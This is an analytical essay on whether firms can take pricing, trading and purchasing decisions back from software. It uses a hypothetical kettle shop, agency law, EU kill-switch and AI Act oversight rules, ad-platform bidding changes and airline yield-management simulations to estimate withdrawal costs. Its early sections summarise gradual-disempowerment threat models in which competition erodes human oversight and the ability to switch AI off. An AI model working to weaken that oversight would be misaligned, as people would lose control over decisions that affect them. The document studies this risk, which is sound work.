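# The competitive cost of taking economic decisions back from AI

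## How handing decisions to software could become hard to reverse

Firms in many industries let software decide what to charge, trade and buy. One worry is that a firm could keep the right to take these decisions back but find it too expensive to do so. A hypothetical online shop, for example, might use a program that checks rivals' prices every few minutes and adjusts the shop's own without staff approval. The contract allows the owner to switch the program off, and the staff still have the spreadsheet they used before. But the shop's rivals run similar programs. If one of them cuts the price of a kettle at nine in the morning, the staff might not notice until noon, and by then shoppers who compare prices would have bought elsewhere.

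Economic delegation means letting software make decisions about prices, trades or purchases that bind the firm without a person approving each one. Withdrawal means ending the delegation and returning those decisions to people. A delegation has formal revocability if the firm has the legal right and technical means to end it, as the kettle shop does. It has effective revocability if the firm can end it and stay in business on acceptable terms, which the shop's owner doubts. Testing this requires a figure for "acceptable", and people will disagree about what it should be. An owner with savings might accept two lean years that a lender would not.

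### The argument as a set of premises

The case for thinking that formal revocability can outlast effective revocability runs as follows.

1. For some economic decision, software decides better than people do, or faster.
2. A firm's rivals hand that decision to software.
3. A firm that returns the decision to people loses profit.
4. The loss is large enough to deter the firm from withdrawing, or to ruin it if it withdraws.
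5. So the firm keeps its right to withdraw and never uses it.

Everything above the conclusion is empirical, at least in part, and could be true of one market and false of the next.

Whether software decides better or faster than people depends on the task, and quality and speed need separate tests. A test of quality would require people and software to handle comparable products over the same months. If the people earn as much as the software, the software doesn't make better decisions at that task. Speed matters only if conditions change between one human decision and the next. If the kettle shop's rivals changed their prices once a week, a program that repriced every five minutes would gain little over a clerk who repriced each Monday.

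The premise that rivals have adopted the software can be checked by counting the firms that use it, and it fails in any market where the firms with most of the sales still decide by hand. Software may be able to make these decisions without firms using it to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate the invention of AI methods from adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and from diffusion, the wider process by which use spreads. Diffusion can require changes to the structure of firms and to norms and laws, and they describe it as slow in safety-critical areas. Kettle pricing is not safety-critical, so their account gives less reason to doubt adoption in retail than in, say, a hospital's drug purchasing.

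A firm that takes decisions back from software may not lose profit, even if the software is good and its rivals compete hard. A shop whose customers come for repairs and advice, and who rarely compare prices, might lose nothing by going back to a spreadsheet. Testing the premise that withdrawing reduces profit means comparing what a firm earns after withdrawing with what it would have earned otherwise, which can't be observed directly. The most useful evidence would come from a firm that stopped using the software in some branches and kept using it in others while its rivals changed nothing. If profits in the two sets of branches then moved together, the premise would be false for that firm.

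The premise about the size of the loss covers both firms that would be ruined by giving up the software and firms that would be deterred from trying. Whether a firm would be ruined depends on its cash, debts and margins, but whether it is deterred depends on what its managers believe. A manager who overestimates the loss will keep the software even where pricing by hand would cost almost nothing. If firms gave up the software, took the loss and survived on terms their owners accepted, that would be evidence against the premise in their markets.

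Years without any firm taking decisions back from its software would not show that competition prevents firms from doing so, because firms that are happy with their software would also leave it in place. The argument also depends on one firm stopping while its rivals continue. If all the competing firms stopped together, by rule or agreement, no rival would still be using software to adjust its prices.

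### Where the argument comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this argument. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. In the economy, competition between firms drives this shift. Companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage", possibly to the point where they can no longer compete. The paper names four forces behind adoption.

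Competitive pressure is the most direct reason firms might hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, and to predict markets better. Firms would then have reason to give these systems authority as well as routine work.

A second force, which they call scalability asymmetries, arises because software is easier to expand than a staff of experts. An expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a firm can run another copy of a program, day and night, for the price of the computing. Investors therefore favour firms that can grow this way. The effect on the kettle shop depends on how many products it sells. Two clerks could perhaps price fifty products by hand, but they couldn't price fifty thousand.

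Governance gaps are differences in how the law treats people and machines. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems carry few equivalent burdens. Some of the software's advantage may therefore come from the law rather than from the quality of its decisions, and a legislature could reduce that part without changing the technology.

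The last of the four, anticipatory disinvestment, most directly affects whether firms can take decisions back from software. Once firms and workers expect software to take over a task, they stop training for it, possibly well before the software is ready. This leaves fewer skilled people, which makes automation look more necessary. For example, a shop that delegates pricing to software for ten years may have no employees who have ever set a price.

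Kulveit and colleagues do not measure the losses from any of these forces. They were writing about systems more capable than those of January 2025, when they observed that people still made most economic decisions, with partial exceptions including product recommendation, trading and logistics. Their "significant" disadvantage is therefore a forecast, and checking it requires looking at industries that delegated early.

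Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agreed with the paper and added a premise that he thought it had left unstated. Firms, governments and individuals who refuse to let AI systems act autonomously will lose to those who allow it, unless some active coordination mechanism prevents this. He expects such coordination to be very difficult. If it succeeded, the argument could fail even if all its claims about software and profit are right.

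Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story about "management assistant" software that recommends more profitable decisions and then starts managing staff directly. Companies that do not automate their decisions heavily begin to fall behind, so others automate theirs too. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another, and their own boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of dropping out, and both versions end the same way. In his view, competitive pressure works like a control loop that leads to the same outcome whichever firm takes each step.

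Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. This suggests that if a single firm stopped letting AI make its decisions, little would change beyond that firm's own fortunes. In the version with banks, countries that regulate strictly end up loosening their rules or falling behind, so even firms in one country that withdrew together could face the same pressure from abroad. These stories show that the sequence is coherent but not that it is likely. Critch noted that competition probably works differently across industries and that there are also precedents for races to the top.

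Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems are subject to natural selection because they vary, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates, as companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones. He also described how a firm might stop overseeing its software. People check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm drops the checks to save money. It then gives the software vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist, he wrote, "will simply be outcompeted". Hendrycks called this scenario speculative and far from certain.

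In the selection version of the argument, firms that keep slow human checks shrink and firms without them grow, so firms that delegate eventually make most of the market's sales. This can happen whatever managers believe, even if none of them ever considers taking decisions back. The argument is therefore harder to refute by interviewing managers, but if it is right, market share should visibly shift toward firms that delegate.

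Hendrycks and two co-authors restated the claim later that year in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where they compared a company that declines to use AI with a clothing maker that keeps manual looms while its rivals use industrial ones. They added that once AI systems run vital infrastructure, people may not want to pay for the ability to turn them off easily, because easy deactivation would make the service less reliable. Formal revocability would then weaken too, because firms would stop maintaining the technical means to turn the systems off.

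More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argued that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. Such teams could win on efficiency even if the values in their work drift away from what people would have produced without AI. Someone on the team still signs off on the decisions, but that approval can mean very little.

### What competition adds to the theory of authority

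Long before this debate, economists had a theory of how someone can approve decisions without controlling them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and has roughly the same goals.

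Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) who choose a project. The principal's favourite project earns her a profit *B*. She learns enough to identify it with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that rises with *E*. The agent learns his own favourite with probability *e*. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts, since it earns her α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

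*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the cases in which she rubber-stamps the agent's choice. With *E* at 0.2 and *e* at 0.9, she picks the project herself 20 per cent of the time and approves the agent's choice 72 per cent of the time. In the other 8 per cent, neither of them knows enough to act. Her best level of effort satisfies (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), so she puts less effort into informing herself when the agent is better informed or its interests are closer to hers. Similarly, a good pricing program gives the owner of the kettle shop less reason to study prices, and she gradually loses real authority even though her contract stays the same.

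Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applied the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. Park added that the vendor has already limited which recommendations the system will produce, and the firm cannot change those limits by writing better prompts.

In these accounts, a boss loses real authority because someone else knows more or because she has too little time to find out. According to the argument from competition, she can also lose it to pressure from rivals. Suppose the owner knows her market well and has concluded that constant repricing annoys her customers. If information were all that mattered, she would overrule the program. But she may leave it running because she would otherwise lose sales to her rivals.

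The 1997 theory already covers part of this. Aghion and Tirole included a case they called contingent delegation, in which the principal can take authority back at a cost *c* and does so only if the gain from getting her way exceeds *c*. Their examples include impeaching a president and removing a company's management through a takeover. They also listed urgency as a cause of lost control, and rivals who reprice every few minutes create urgency. The new element is that *c* depends on what other firms do. Suppose, with invented figures, that taking pricing back would be worth £100,000 a year to the owner, and would cost her £40,000 if her rivals also priced by hand but £250,000 if they all used software. With the same information in both cases, she would take pricing back in the first and leave it to the software in the second.

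The two routes need different remedies. An owner who has lost real authority through ignorance can recover it by hiring an analyst or demanding better reports, but neither helps an owner whose obstacle is her rivals' behaviour.

### Costly, ruinous, or out of control

Discussions often shift between three claims of very different strength: that taking decisions back from AI is costly, that it is ruinous, and that people have lost control. In Critch's account, companies "begin to fall behind", which is a claim about cost. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests ruin through its reference to hand looms. Kulveit and colleagues start from a disadvantage for firms and end with humanity unable to influence its own institutions.

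Suppose the kettle shop makes a profit of £500,000 a year. If pricing by hand would cut that to £400,000, withdrawal is costly, but the owner can still choose it, much as she might choose to pay her staff above the market rate. If pricing by hand would turn that profit into a loss of £200,000 a year, withdrawal is ruinous unless she can find the money elsewhere. To tell these cases apart, an assessor has to estimate the withdrawal cost, which is the profit a firm gives up by withdrawing instead of carrying on. Rivals may account for only part of that cost. Evidence that software raises profits does not distinguish the two cases, because one would expect to see it in both.

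Even when taking decisions back from software would ruin a business, its owner has not necessarily lost control. An owner who cannot afford to set each price by hand may still be able to impose a price floor, exclude some products, change the program's objective or switch vendors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over consequential objectives and decisions and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Dependence alone does not meet that standard, since people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the rules. An owner can also lose control when taking decisions back would cost little. If she has not looked at her prices for three years, she has little real authority over them, even if she could start setting them again within days at no great expense.

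The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Kulveit and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asked when humans were ever in control. The question has some force for a shop, because a shopkeeper who set prices with a pencil also had to follow her rivals' prices. Mowshowitz answered that no single body was ever in charge, but that people's combined preferences and decisions still did most to shape what happened. Both could be right about the kettle shop. Its owner was never fully free to decide, and she may be less free now, so a high withdrawal cost could mean that she has lost control or only that the software is useful.

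To judge whether a firm can still take a particular decision back, an assessor would first establish who has the right to end the delegation. The assessor would then calculate what ending it would cost, test whether people could do the work, and find out whether rivals could end their own delegation at the same time.

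## Establishing who has the right to take a decision back

The owner of the kettle shop can switch the pricing program off, but her right to take pricing back depends on the law, her contract with the vendor and any platform through which the program acts. A firm that delegates several decisions may be free to take one back but need someone else's consent to take back another.

### Listing what the firm has delegated

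An assessor would record which decisions the software makes, within what limits, for how long, and with which customers, suppliers or platforms. Suppose the kettle shop also lets software reorder stock and bid for display advertisements on other companies' websites. Its list might look like this.

| Decision | Limits | Duration | Counterparties | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices on the shop's website | Never below cost | Twelve-month contract | Shoppers | The owner, who still owes the vendor's fees |
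| Reordering stock | £5,000 a month | Permission expires monthly | Thirty suppliers | The owner, though accepted orders stand |
| Bids for display advertisements | £200 a day | No end date | An advertising platform | The owner can stop advertising, but the platform decides whether she may bid by hand |

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest other properties worth recording, including how much freedom the software has to choose its own sub-tasks, how often anyone monitors it and whether its actions can be undone. They class a financial trade as irreversible and a draft email as reversible. Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether the firm can end the delegation. The owner may be free to switch off the reordering program tonight but still have to accept the 400 kettles it bought this morning.

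Written limits can also understate what a firm has handed over. As *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, the law gives an agent implied authority to do whatever it reasonably understands its task to require. An instruction to keep kettles in stock might cover paying for express delivery, even if nobody wrote that down. An assessor should therefore read the program's activity log as well as its settings.

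### Revoking an agent's authority

Agency law applies when one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to act on her behalf and commit her to contracts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between persons, and a shop's pricing program is not a person. The law applies directly if an outside company runs the program and makes deals for the shop. If the shop runs the program itself, agency law is only an analogy, although the shop can still owe money to the people its program dealt with.

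In general, a principal can revoke an agent's authority whenever she likes. The UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016) concerned an Australian winemaker, Angove's, whose English agent became insolvent in April 2012. Two British retailers had not yet paid about A$875,000 for wine the agent had sold them. Two days after the insolvency, Angove's gave notice ending the agreement and the agent's authority to collect the money. The agent's liquidators argued that this authority had survived because the agent needed it to recover its commission. The court disagreed and held that the notice had taken effect immediately.

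Lord Sumption, who gave the judgment, explained that a principal can revoke authority even if the contract calls it irrevocable, though she may then owe damages. An agent can commit the principal as if she had agreed in person. The relationship therefore depends on loyalty, and courts do not force people to stay in it. If the kettle shop withdrew a vendor's authority when their contract forbade it, the vendor could sue for its losses but would have no right to keep making deals in the shop's name.

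The main exception covers authority given as security. The parties must have agreed that the authority is irrevocable and intended it to protect the agent's own interest, such as a debt. A lender that financed the shop's stock might hold authority to sell the stock and keep the proceeds, and the owner could not revoke that authority until she repaid the loan. A vendor that only wants to keep earning fees has no such protection, because the court held that an agent's interest in future commission is not enough. The US rule is similar.

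Revocation does not undo commitments already made. Angove's still owed commission on the sales its agent had arranged before the notice, and the kettle shop would still owe its suppliers for orders they had accepted.

The shop might even have to pay for orders the agent placed after the owner revoked its authority. Under the US rules, an agent keeps apparent authority as long as a third party can reasonably believe the principal still authorises it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that conventional notice cannot keep pace with an AI agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed. If the owner switched off her agent's authority at noon and emailed her thirty suppliers at two, she could be liable for anything it ordered in between. The paper describes a registry that would record revocations, but whether an entry would count as notice to outsiders depends on legislation.

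### Vendor contracts and technical controls

A contract with a software vendor mostly affects the cost of using the right to withdraw. If the kettle shop's contract has nine months left at £1,000 a month, the owner can start setting prices by hand tomorrow but will still owe £9,000. An assessor would look for the notice period, any early-termination fee and the terms for getting the shop's data back. The data may matter more than the fee, since staff who take over pricing will want to know how many kettles sold the last time the price was £30. In finance, regulators also require exit plans for some outsourced services.

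Firms can also build the right to withdraw into the software's permissions. A spending mandate might let a purchasing program spend up to £5,000 with named suppliers until 31 March, after which the payment system rejects its orders. Unlike an open-ended permission, which someone has to revoke, this mandate ends unless someone renews it. The firm loses that advantage if it sets the mandate to renew automatically.

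Withdrawal becomes harder when programs authorise other programs. *VERA* (2026) describes two ways in which revocation can go wrong. It can miss a program that another company runs, or it can cut off a program that still has authority from elsewhere. The paper treats delegations as a network *G* of links and defines the programs that should lose authority when a firm cancels one link *e* as

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

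Here reach(*G*) is the set of programs that the firm has authorised, directly or through other programs, and the backslash means "without". Suppose the kettle shop authorises a buying program and a pricing program, and both authorise a delivery program. The buying program also authorises a customs program at a logistics company. If the owner cancels the link to the buying program, the buying and customs programs lose their authority. The delivery program keeps its authority because the pricing program still authorises it.

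Cancelling everything downstream of the buying program would also have stopped deliveries, while working only from the shop's own records would have left the customs program running. The formula applies only where one surviving chain of authority is enough, and a firm that required two approvals would need a different rule. Under either rule, the owner can withdraw completely only if someone has recorded the links, including those inside other companies.

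### What regulators require

Since January 2018, Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". This means they must be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders on any trading venue they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order.

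Suppose a firm has 4,000 unexecuted orders in the market when one of its algorithms malfunctions. The kill switch can cancel them in seconds, but someone still has to decide when to sell the shares the algorithm has already bought, and someone has to set the firm's prices the next morning. If none of its traders can set those prices, the firm must restart the algorithm or stay out of the market. The kettle shop's off switch is limited in the same way, since it leaves every price where the program last set it until a member of staff changes it.

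The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them in a particular situation, can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can halt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The power to override comes closer to returning a decision to people than a kill switch does, because the overseer can substitute her own answer.

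These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the human-oversight duties for the Annex III uses. Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that the EU had only gained time.

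Article 14 will apply to few of the decisions discussed here. Annex III covers software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, but not software for ordinary retail pricing, securities trading or purchasing. A health insurer will therefore need an override for its pricing software, while the kettle shop will have only the controls its vendor chooses to supply. Laws that restrict pricing software across a whole market work differently because they also bind a firm's rivals.

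### When software or a platform leaves no manual option

A firm sometimes has the legal right to end a delegation but no technical means of doing so. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money when certain conditions hold. If its author included no function to pause or change it, the parties may be unable to stop it even when they all want to. Suppose the kettle shop had put £20,000 into a smart contract that paid a supplier whenever the shop's stock fell below 100 kettles. The owner could refuse to add more money, but the program would go on paying out the deposit, and to recover it she would have to ask the supplier to return it or sue for it.

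Advertising platforms are a more common example. Advertisers on Google typically pay for each click on their ads, and either a person or a program decides how much to bid. With Manual CPC (cost per click), advertisers set the most they will pay for a click. Google has been withdrawing this option from some kinds of advertising but not others.

The first change returned some decisions to people. Under Enhanced CPC, the advertiser set a bid and Google's software raised or lowered it according to the chance of a sale. Google ended the system for search and display advertisements in the week of 31 March 2025, according to its page *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*. Campaigns whose owners had not chosen another method went back to Manual CPC.

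Display advertisers are losing the option to set click bids by hand. Google is moving their campaigns to its Demand Gen product, where it lists Manual CPC as unsupported. Search Engine Land's *Moving from Google Display to Demand Gen* reports that advertisers cannot create standalone display campaigns from January 2027, and that Google expects to start moving the remaining ones automatically later that year. The suggested replacement for Manual CPC is Target CPC, which is automated. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Max CPC*, notes that under Target CPC a single click may cost more or less than the figure the advertiser enters, and that Demand Gen has no hard cap on the price of a click.

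Google still offers manual bidding elsewhere, and in November 2026 it was adding to it. *Google Ads gains new-customer-only bidding for Manual CPC campaigns* (Rijo, 2026) describes a setting, visible to some advertisers, that restricts a manual campaign to new customers. In the same menu, Google recommends switching to automated bidding. Other platforms have removed similar controls. Microsoft ended manual bidding for new native image and feed campaigns in April 2024, and in February 2026 Apple replaced a cap on what App Store advertisers paid per customer action with a target.

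A display advertiser in Demand Gen can still change its budget or stop advertising. To decide for itself what each click is worth, it would have to leave Google's network, which Google says includes more than 2 million sites and apps, or find another way to buy space on them. Whether the advertiser has a formal right to take this decision back therefore depends on Google, not on the advertiser's own contracts or staff.

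### Platforms that can veto delegation

Platforms can also prevent firms from delegating in the first place. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) mainly ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an AI agent to do what she is already allowed to do by hand. They define a delegation right as her authority to appoint such an agent. She can revoke the appointment, which covers only what her account already permits, and she remains the account holder.

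Their model has three parties: a user, the company that provides her agent, and a platform. Each invests before knowing how they will divide the gains. The user might spend time setting up the agent, while its provider adapts it to the platform. The model then divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds over every order in which the three could join.

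Suppose, with invented figures, that the user, the provider and the platform can make £60,000 a year together. If the platform can shut the agent out, no two of them can make anything without the third, and each receives £20,000. If a protected right lets the user and the provider make £30,000 without the platform, those two receive £25,000 each and the platform receives £10,000.

How the gain is divided affects how much the user is willing to invest. Suppose that spending £7,000 on staff time would raise the joint gain by £18,000. If the platform had a veto, the user would receive a third of the increase, or £6,000, and would not spend the money. If she had a protected right, and she and the provider could secure half of the increase without the platform, she would receive £7,500 of the increase, which would more than cover the cost.

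Zhang and Xu do not conclude that users should always decide, because an agent can overload a platform, weaken its fraud checks or expose other people's data, and its provider does not bear all of that harm. They contrast shopping, citing a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, with messaging, where an agent reads messages from people who never agreed to its presence. As a compromise, they propose certifying agents. A platform could refuse an uncertified agent but could not exclude a certified one merely for being automated. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate the effects of any real dispute.

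Certification would also require that users be able to end an agent's authority without closing their accounts. Doing so would cancel the agent's credentials and stop its pending actions. This would protect an account holder who wants to do the work by hand again, but only if the platform still allows it. In Google's Demand Gen, for example, an advertiser could dismiss an outside agent that managed its campaigns, but Google's software would still set the bid for every click.

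## Calculating what withdrawal would cost

An owner who has the right to take a decision back still has to work out what using it would cost her, and how much of that cost comes from her rivals' behaviour. For this, an assessor needs three profit figures for the same firm over the same period, such as a year:

- *DD* is the firm's profit when it and all its rivals delegate the decision to software.
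- *MD* is its profit when it alone decides by hand, or manually, while its rivals still delegate.
- *MM* is its profit when every firm decides by hand.

The first letter stands for the firm's own choice and the second for its rivals' choice. The withdrawal cost is *DD* − *MD*, and adding and subtracting *MM* splits it in two:

*DD* − *MD* = (*DD* − *MM*) + (*MM* − *MD*).

The first bracket is the forgone benefit, the part of the cost that would remain even if every rival withdrew too. The second is the competitive penalty, which arises only because rivals keep delegating. Suppose again that pricing by hand would cut the kettle shop's yearly profit from £500,000 to £400,000 if it acted alone, but only to £470,000 if all the shops did the same. Withdrawing alone (unilateral withdrawal) would cost the shop £100,000, of which £30,000 is forgone benefit and £70,000 is competitive penalty. If all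 the shops withdrew together (joint withdrawal), it would lose only the £30,000.

The identity is true whatever the numbers are, so the hard part is estimating them. The owner can read *DD* from her accounts. She could estimate *MD* by pricing some products by hand for a few months. But she can't observe *MM* unless her rivals cooperate, which is why simulations are useful.

Withdrawal also has a one-off transition cost, the money and time needed to rebuild the staff, skills and systems for making decisions by hand. The identity compares one year of normal trading with another, so this cost doesn't belong in it. An assessor would compare the yearly loss with the firm's profit margin, and the transition cost with its cash.

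### Yield management in a simulated market

Airlines are a good worked example because researchers have simulated all three situations. Yield management software sets how many seats to sell at each price as bookings come in. Leisure travellers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late and will pay more. Wilson (1995), in *The Value of Revenue Management Innovation in a Competitive Airline Industry*, gives the example of a flight with one seat left. The airline can sell it now to a holidaymaker for $100 or hold it for an executive who might turn up and pay $300. Holding the seat earns more on average if the chance of the executive appearing is better than one in three. The software makes this kind of comparison for every seat, using forecasts based on past bookings.

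*Impacts of yield management in competitive airline markets* (Belobaba and Wilson, 1997) was the first known study to account for the yield management software that competing airlines used. Earlier studies looked at one airline at a time and commonly estimated that the software raised revenue by 2 to 5%. Because they left out competitors, their estimates could not be divided into a forgone benefit and a competitive penalty. The 1997 study used a simulator built at Boeing, and Wilson's thesis gives the details.

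Two identical airlines fly the same route at the same hour, each with one 100-seat aircraft. Average demand equals 90% of the seats, but only about 80% are filled because some passengers find no flight and fare that suit them. Two thirds of the demand is for leisure travel. Both airlines sell tickets at $100, $80, $50 and $40. The $100 ticket has no restrictions. The $40 ticket is non-refundable and must be booked fourteen days ahead for a return journey that includes a Saturday night away.

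Each simulated passenger adds a dollar value for the nuisance of a ticket's restrictions to its fare, then picks the ticket with the lowest total. The $40 ticket feels like $60 to the average leisure traveller and $90 to the average business traveller. An airline without the software accepts every request until the plane is full. An airline with the software closes the cheap fares early when it forecasts enough late demand at higher fares.

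Belobaba and Wilson compared each airline's revenue with what it earned when neither airline had the software. When only one adopted it, that airline's revenue rose by 8.2% and its rival's fell by 1.4%. When both adopted it, each airline's revenue rose by about 8.3%.

With the baseline set at 100, *MM* is 100, *DD* is 108.3 and *MD* is 98.6, all measured in revenue for now. An airline that withdrew alone would therefore lose 9.7 units, or about 9.0% of the 108.3 it now earns. Only 1.3 of those percentage points are competitive penalty. The other 7.7 are forgone benefit, which the airline would lose even if its rival withdrew too.

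These figures probably overstate the cost of returning the decision to people, because the simulation compares the software with accepting everyone until the seats run out. A competent human analyst would do better than that. She might know that the Friday evening flight always fills with executives and hold back twenty seats for them. Her revenue would be between the two simulated cases, or conceivably above both.

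### Where the extra revenue comes from

The airline without the software loses revenue because it accepts the passengers its rival turns away. Once the rival stops selling its $40 fare, leisure travellers who still want to fly that day book with the other airline. That airline's plane fills up earlier, so executives who call in the last week find seats only on the rival's flight.

But the rival's loss accounts for little of the adopter's 8.2% gain. The two airlines start with equal revenue, so even if every dollar the rival lost had gone to the adopter, it would explain only about a sixth of that gain. Wilson concluded that the gains come largely from passengers and only marginally from the rival. Some leisure travellers who would have bought the $40 ticket find it gone and pay $50 or $80.

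When both airlines have the software, they carry about as many passengers as when neither had it. Their revenue is 8.3% higher, so the average fare must have risen by about 8%. Some travellers do benefit, since an executive who books the day before is more likely to find a seat, though an expensive one. Most of the forgone benefit in this market is money that would go back to passengers if both airlines gave up the software. An airline's lender would count that money as a loss, but a consumer regulator might not.

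### A weaker airline flying at the same hour

The competitive penalty can also make up most of the cost. In a second set of simulations, one airline has two flights a day, at 9 am and 5 pm, when most people want to travel. Its weaker rival has one flight, and the schedules overlap when that flight also leaves at 5 pm.

If both airlines use yield management, the weaker one earns 2.2% more than when neither does. If only the stronger airline uses it, the weaker one earns 4.8% less. So if both now use it and the weaker airline gives it up, that airline's revenue falls about 6.8%, from 102.2 to 95.2, where 100 is its revenue when neither uses yield management. The competitive penalty, which is the fall below 100, makes up 4.8 of the 7.0 points lost, or over two thirds.

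The timetable explains the difference. Of the 270 people who want to fly, about 135 want the 100 seats at 9 am, and the other 135 or so have 200 seats to choose from across two flights at 5 pm. Only the stronger airline flies in the morning, so its software can fill that plane with the passengers who pay most. Many of the leisure travellers it turns away move to the evening. The stronger airline restricts cheap seats then too, so these travellers end up on the weaker airline's flight, which leaves at the same time and accepts everyone.

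If the weaker airline has the software too, it can refuse some of these passengers or sell them more expensive tickets. Wilson found that it moved about six passengers per flight from the cheapest fare to the middle ones. It could do little more with so many spare seats in the evening, so it gained little over the baseline, and the software mostly protected it from its rival's software.

Moving the weaker airline's flight to 1 pm changes the result. Most passengers then stick to the time of day they prefer, so the stronger airline finds it harder to shift its low-fare customers to its rival. The table gives withdrawal costs calculated from Wilson's results. The second and third columns compare the airline's revenue per flight with the baseline in which neither airline has the software.

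| Airline that withdraws | Both delegate | It alone stops | Withdrawal cost, as share of current revenue | Share of that cost due to competitive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two identical airlines | +8.3% | −1.4% | 9.0% | 14% |
| Weaker airline, flying at 1 pm | +7.4% | −2.2% | 8.9% | 23% |
| Weaker airline, flying at 5 pm | +2.2% | −4.8% | 6.8% | 69% |
| Stronger airline, rival flying at 5 pm | +26.9% | −0.9% | 21.9% | 3% |

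The airline with the lowest withdrawal cost in the table therefore suffers most from competition. The stronger airline would lose over three times as large a share of its revenue by withdrawing, but hardly any of that loss would come from its rival's software. It would have little reason to agree to joint withdrawal, which would cost it about 21% of its revenue and the weaker airline only about 2%.

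### How full the planes are

All of these figures assume demand at 90% of seats, and they change quickly as demand changes. On a half-empty plane the airline can accept everyone who asks, so there is nothing for the software to decide. Wilson cites earlier research suggesting that yield management makes no significant difference to revenue once demand falls below about 70% of seats. An airline could presumably let people manage its quiet midweek flights in February at almost no cost, even if it could not afford to do so in August.

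At 80%, adopting the software raised an airline's revenue by 3 to 5% whatever its rival used, so withdrawing would cost it roughly that much. Belobaba and Wilson found that at this level an airline gained 3.1% if it alone had the software, and that each airline gained more if both had it. When many seats are empty, leisure travellers who can't get a cheap ticket from the adopter buy one from the other airline. If both airlines restrict cheap seats, more of these travellers have to pay a higher fare.

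At 100%, a sole adopter gained 21.8%, and each airline gained 17.6% when both adopted. Losing the 17.6% gain would cost an airline 15% of its current revenue (17.6 divided by 117.6), before any competitive penalty.

Wilson also ran the identical airlines with demand at 120% of seats, about the most that a real market might sustain. Each gained about 43% in revenue if both had the software, and an airline without it lost 3.1% if its rival had it. Withdrawing alone would cost 32% of current revenue, of which the competitive penalty accounts for about two percentage points. The airline without the software accepts everyone, so it is already so full of people on the cheapest fare that its rival can hardly reduce its revenue further. In the overlapping schedule, competition would account for only about 14% of the weaker airline's withdrawal cost, compared with 69% before.

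An assessor who used figures from a busy summer would therefore find that withdrawal was very expensive and that little of the cost came from rivals. Figures for the whole year would give a lower cost, and for some airlines a larger share of it would come from rivals.

### From lost revenue to lost profit

The identity is about profit, while the simulations report revenue. For an airline with a fixed schedule, a fall in revenue reduces profit by almost the same amount, because crew, fuel and landing fees cost nearly the same whatever passengers pay. The airline wouldn't save money by carrying fewer people, because in the simulation of identical airlines, the one without the software carried slightly more passengers than before. It would save the software's licence fee but would have to pay the analysts.

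Suppose one of the two identical airlines has revenue of £100 million a year and costs of £95 million, which leaves a profit of £5 million. Withdrawing alone would cut its revenue to £91 million, so with costs unchanged it would lose £4 million a year. If both airlines withdrew, its revenue would fall to £92.3 million and it would still lose £2.7 million a year.

If it were the weaker airline with the overlapping flight, withdrawing alone would turn its £5 million profit into a £1.8 million loss. If its rivals withdrew too, it would keep a profit of about £2.8 million. Both airlines would lose money by withdrawing alone, but an agreement among rivals could make withdrawal affordable for this one and not the other.

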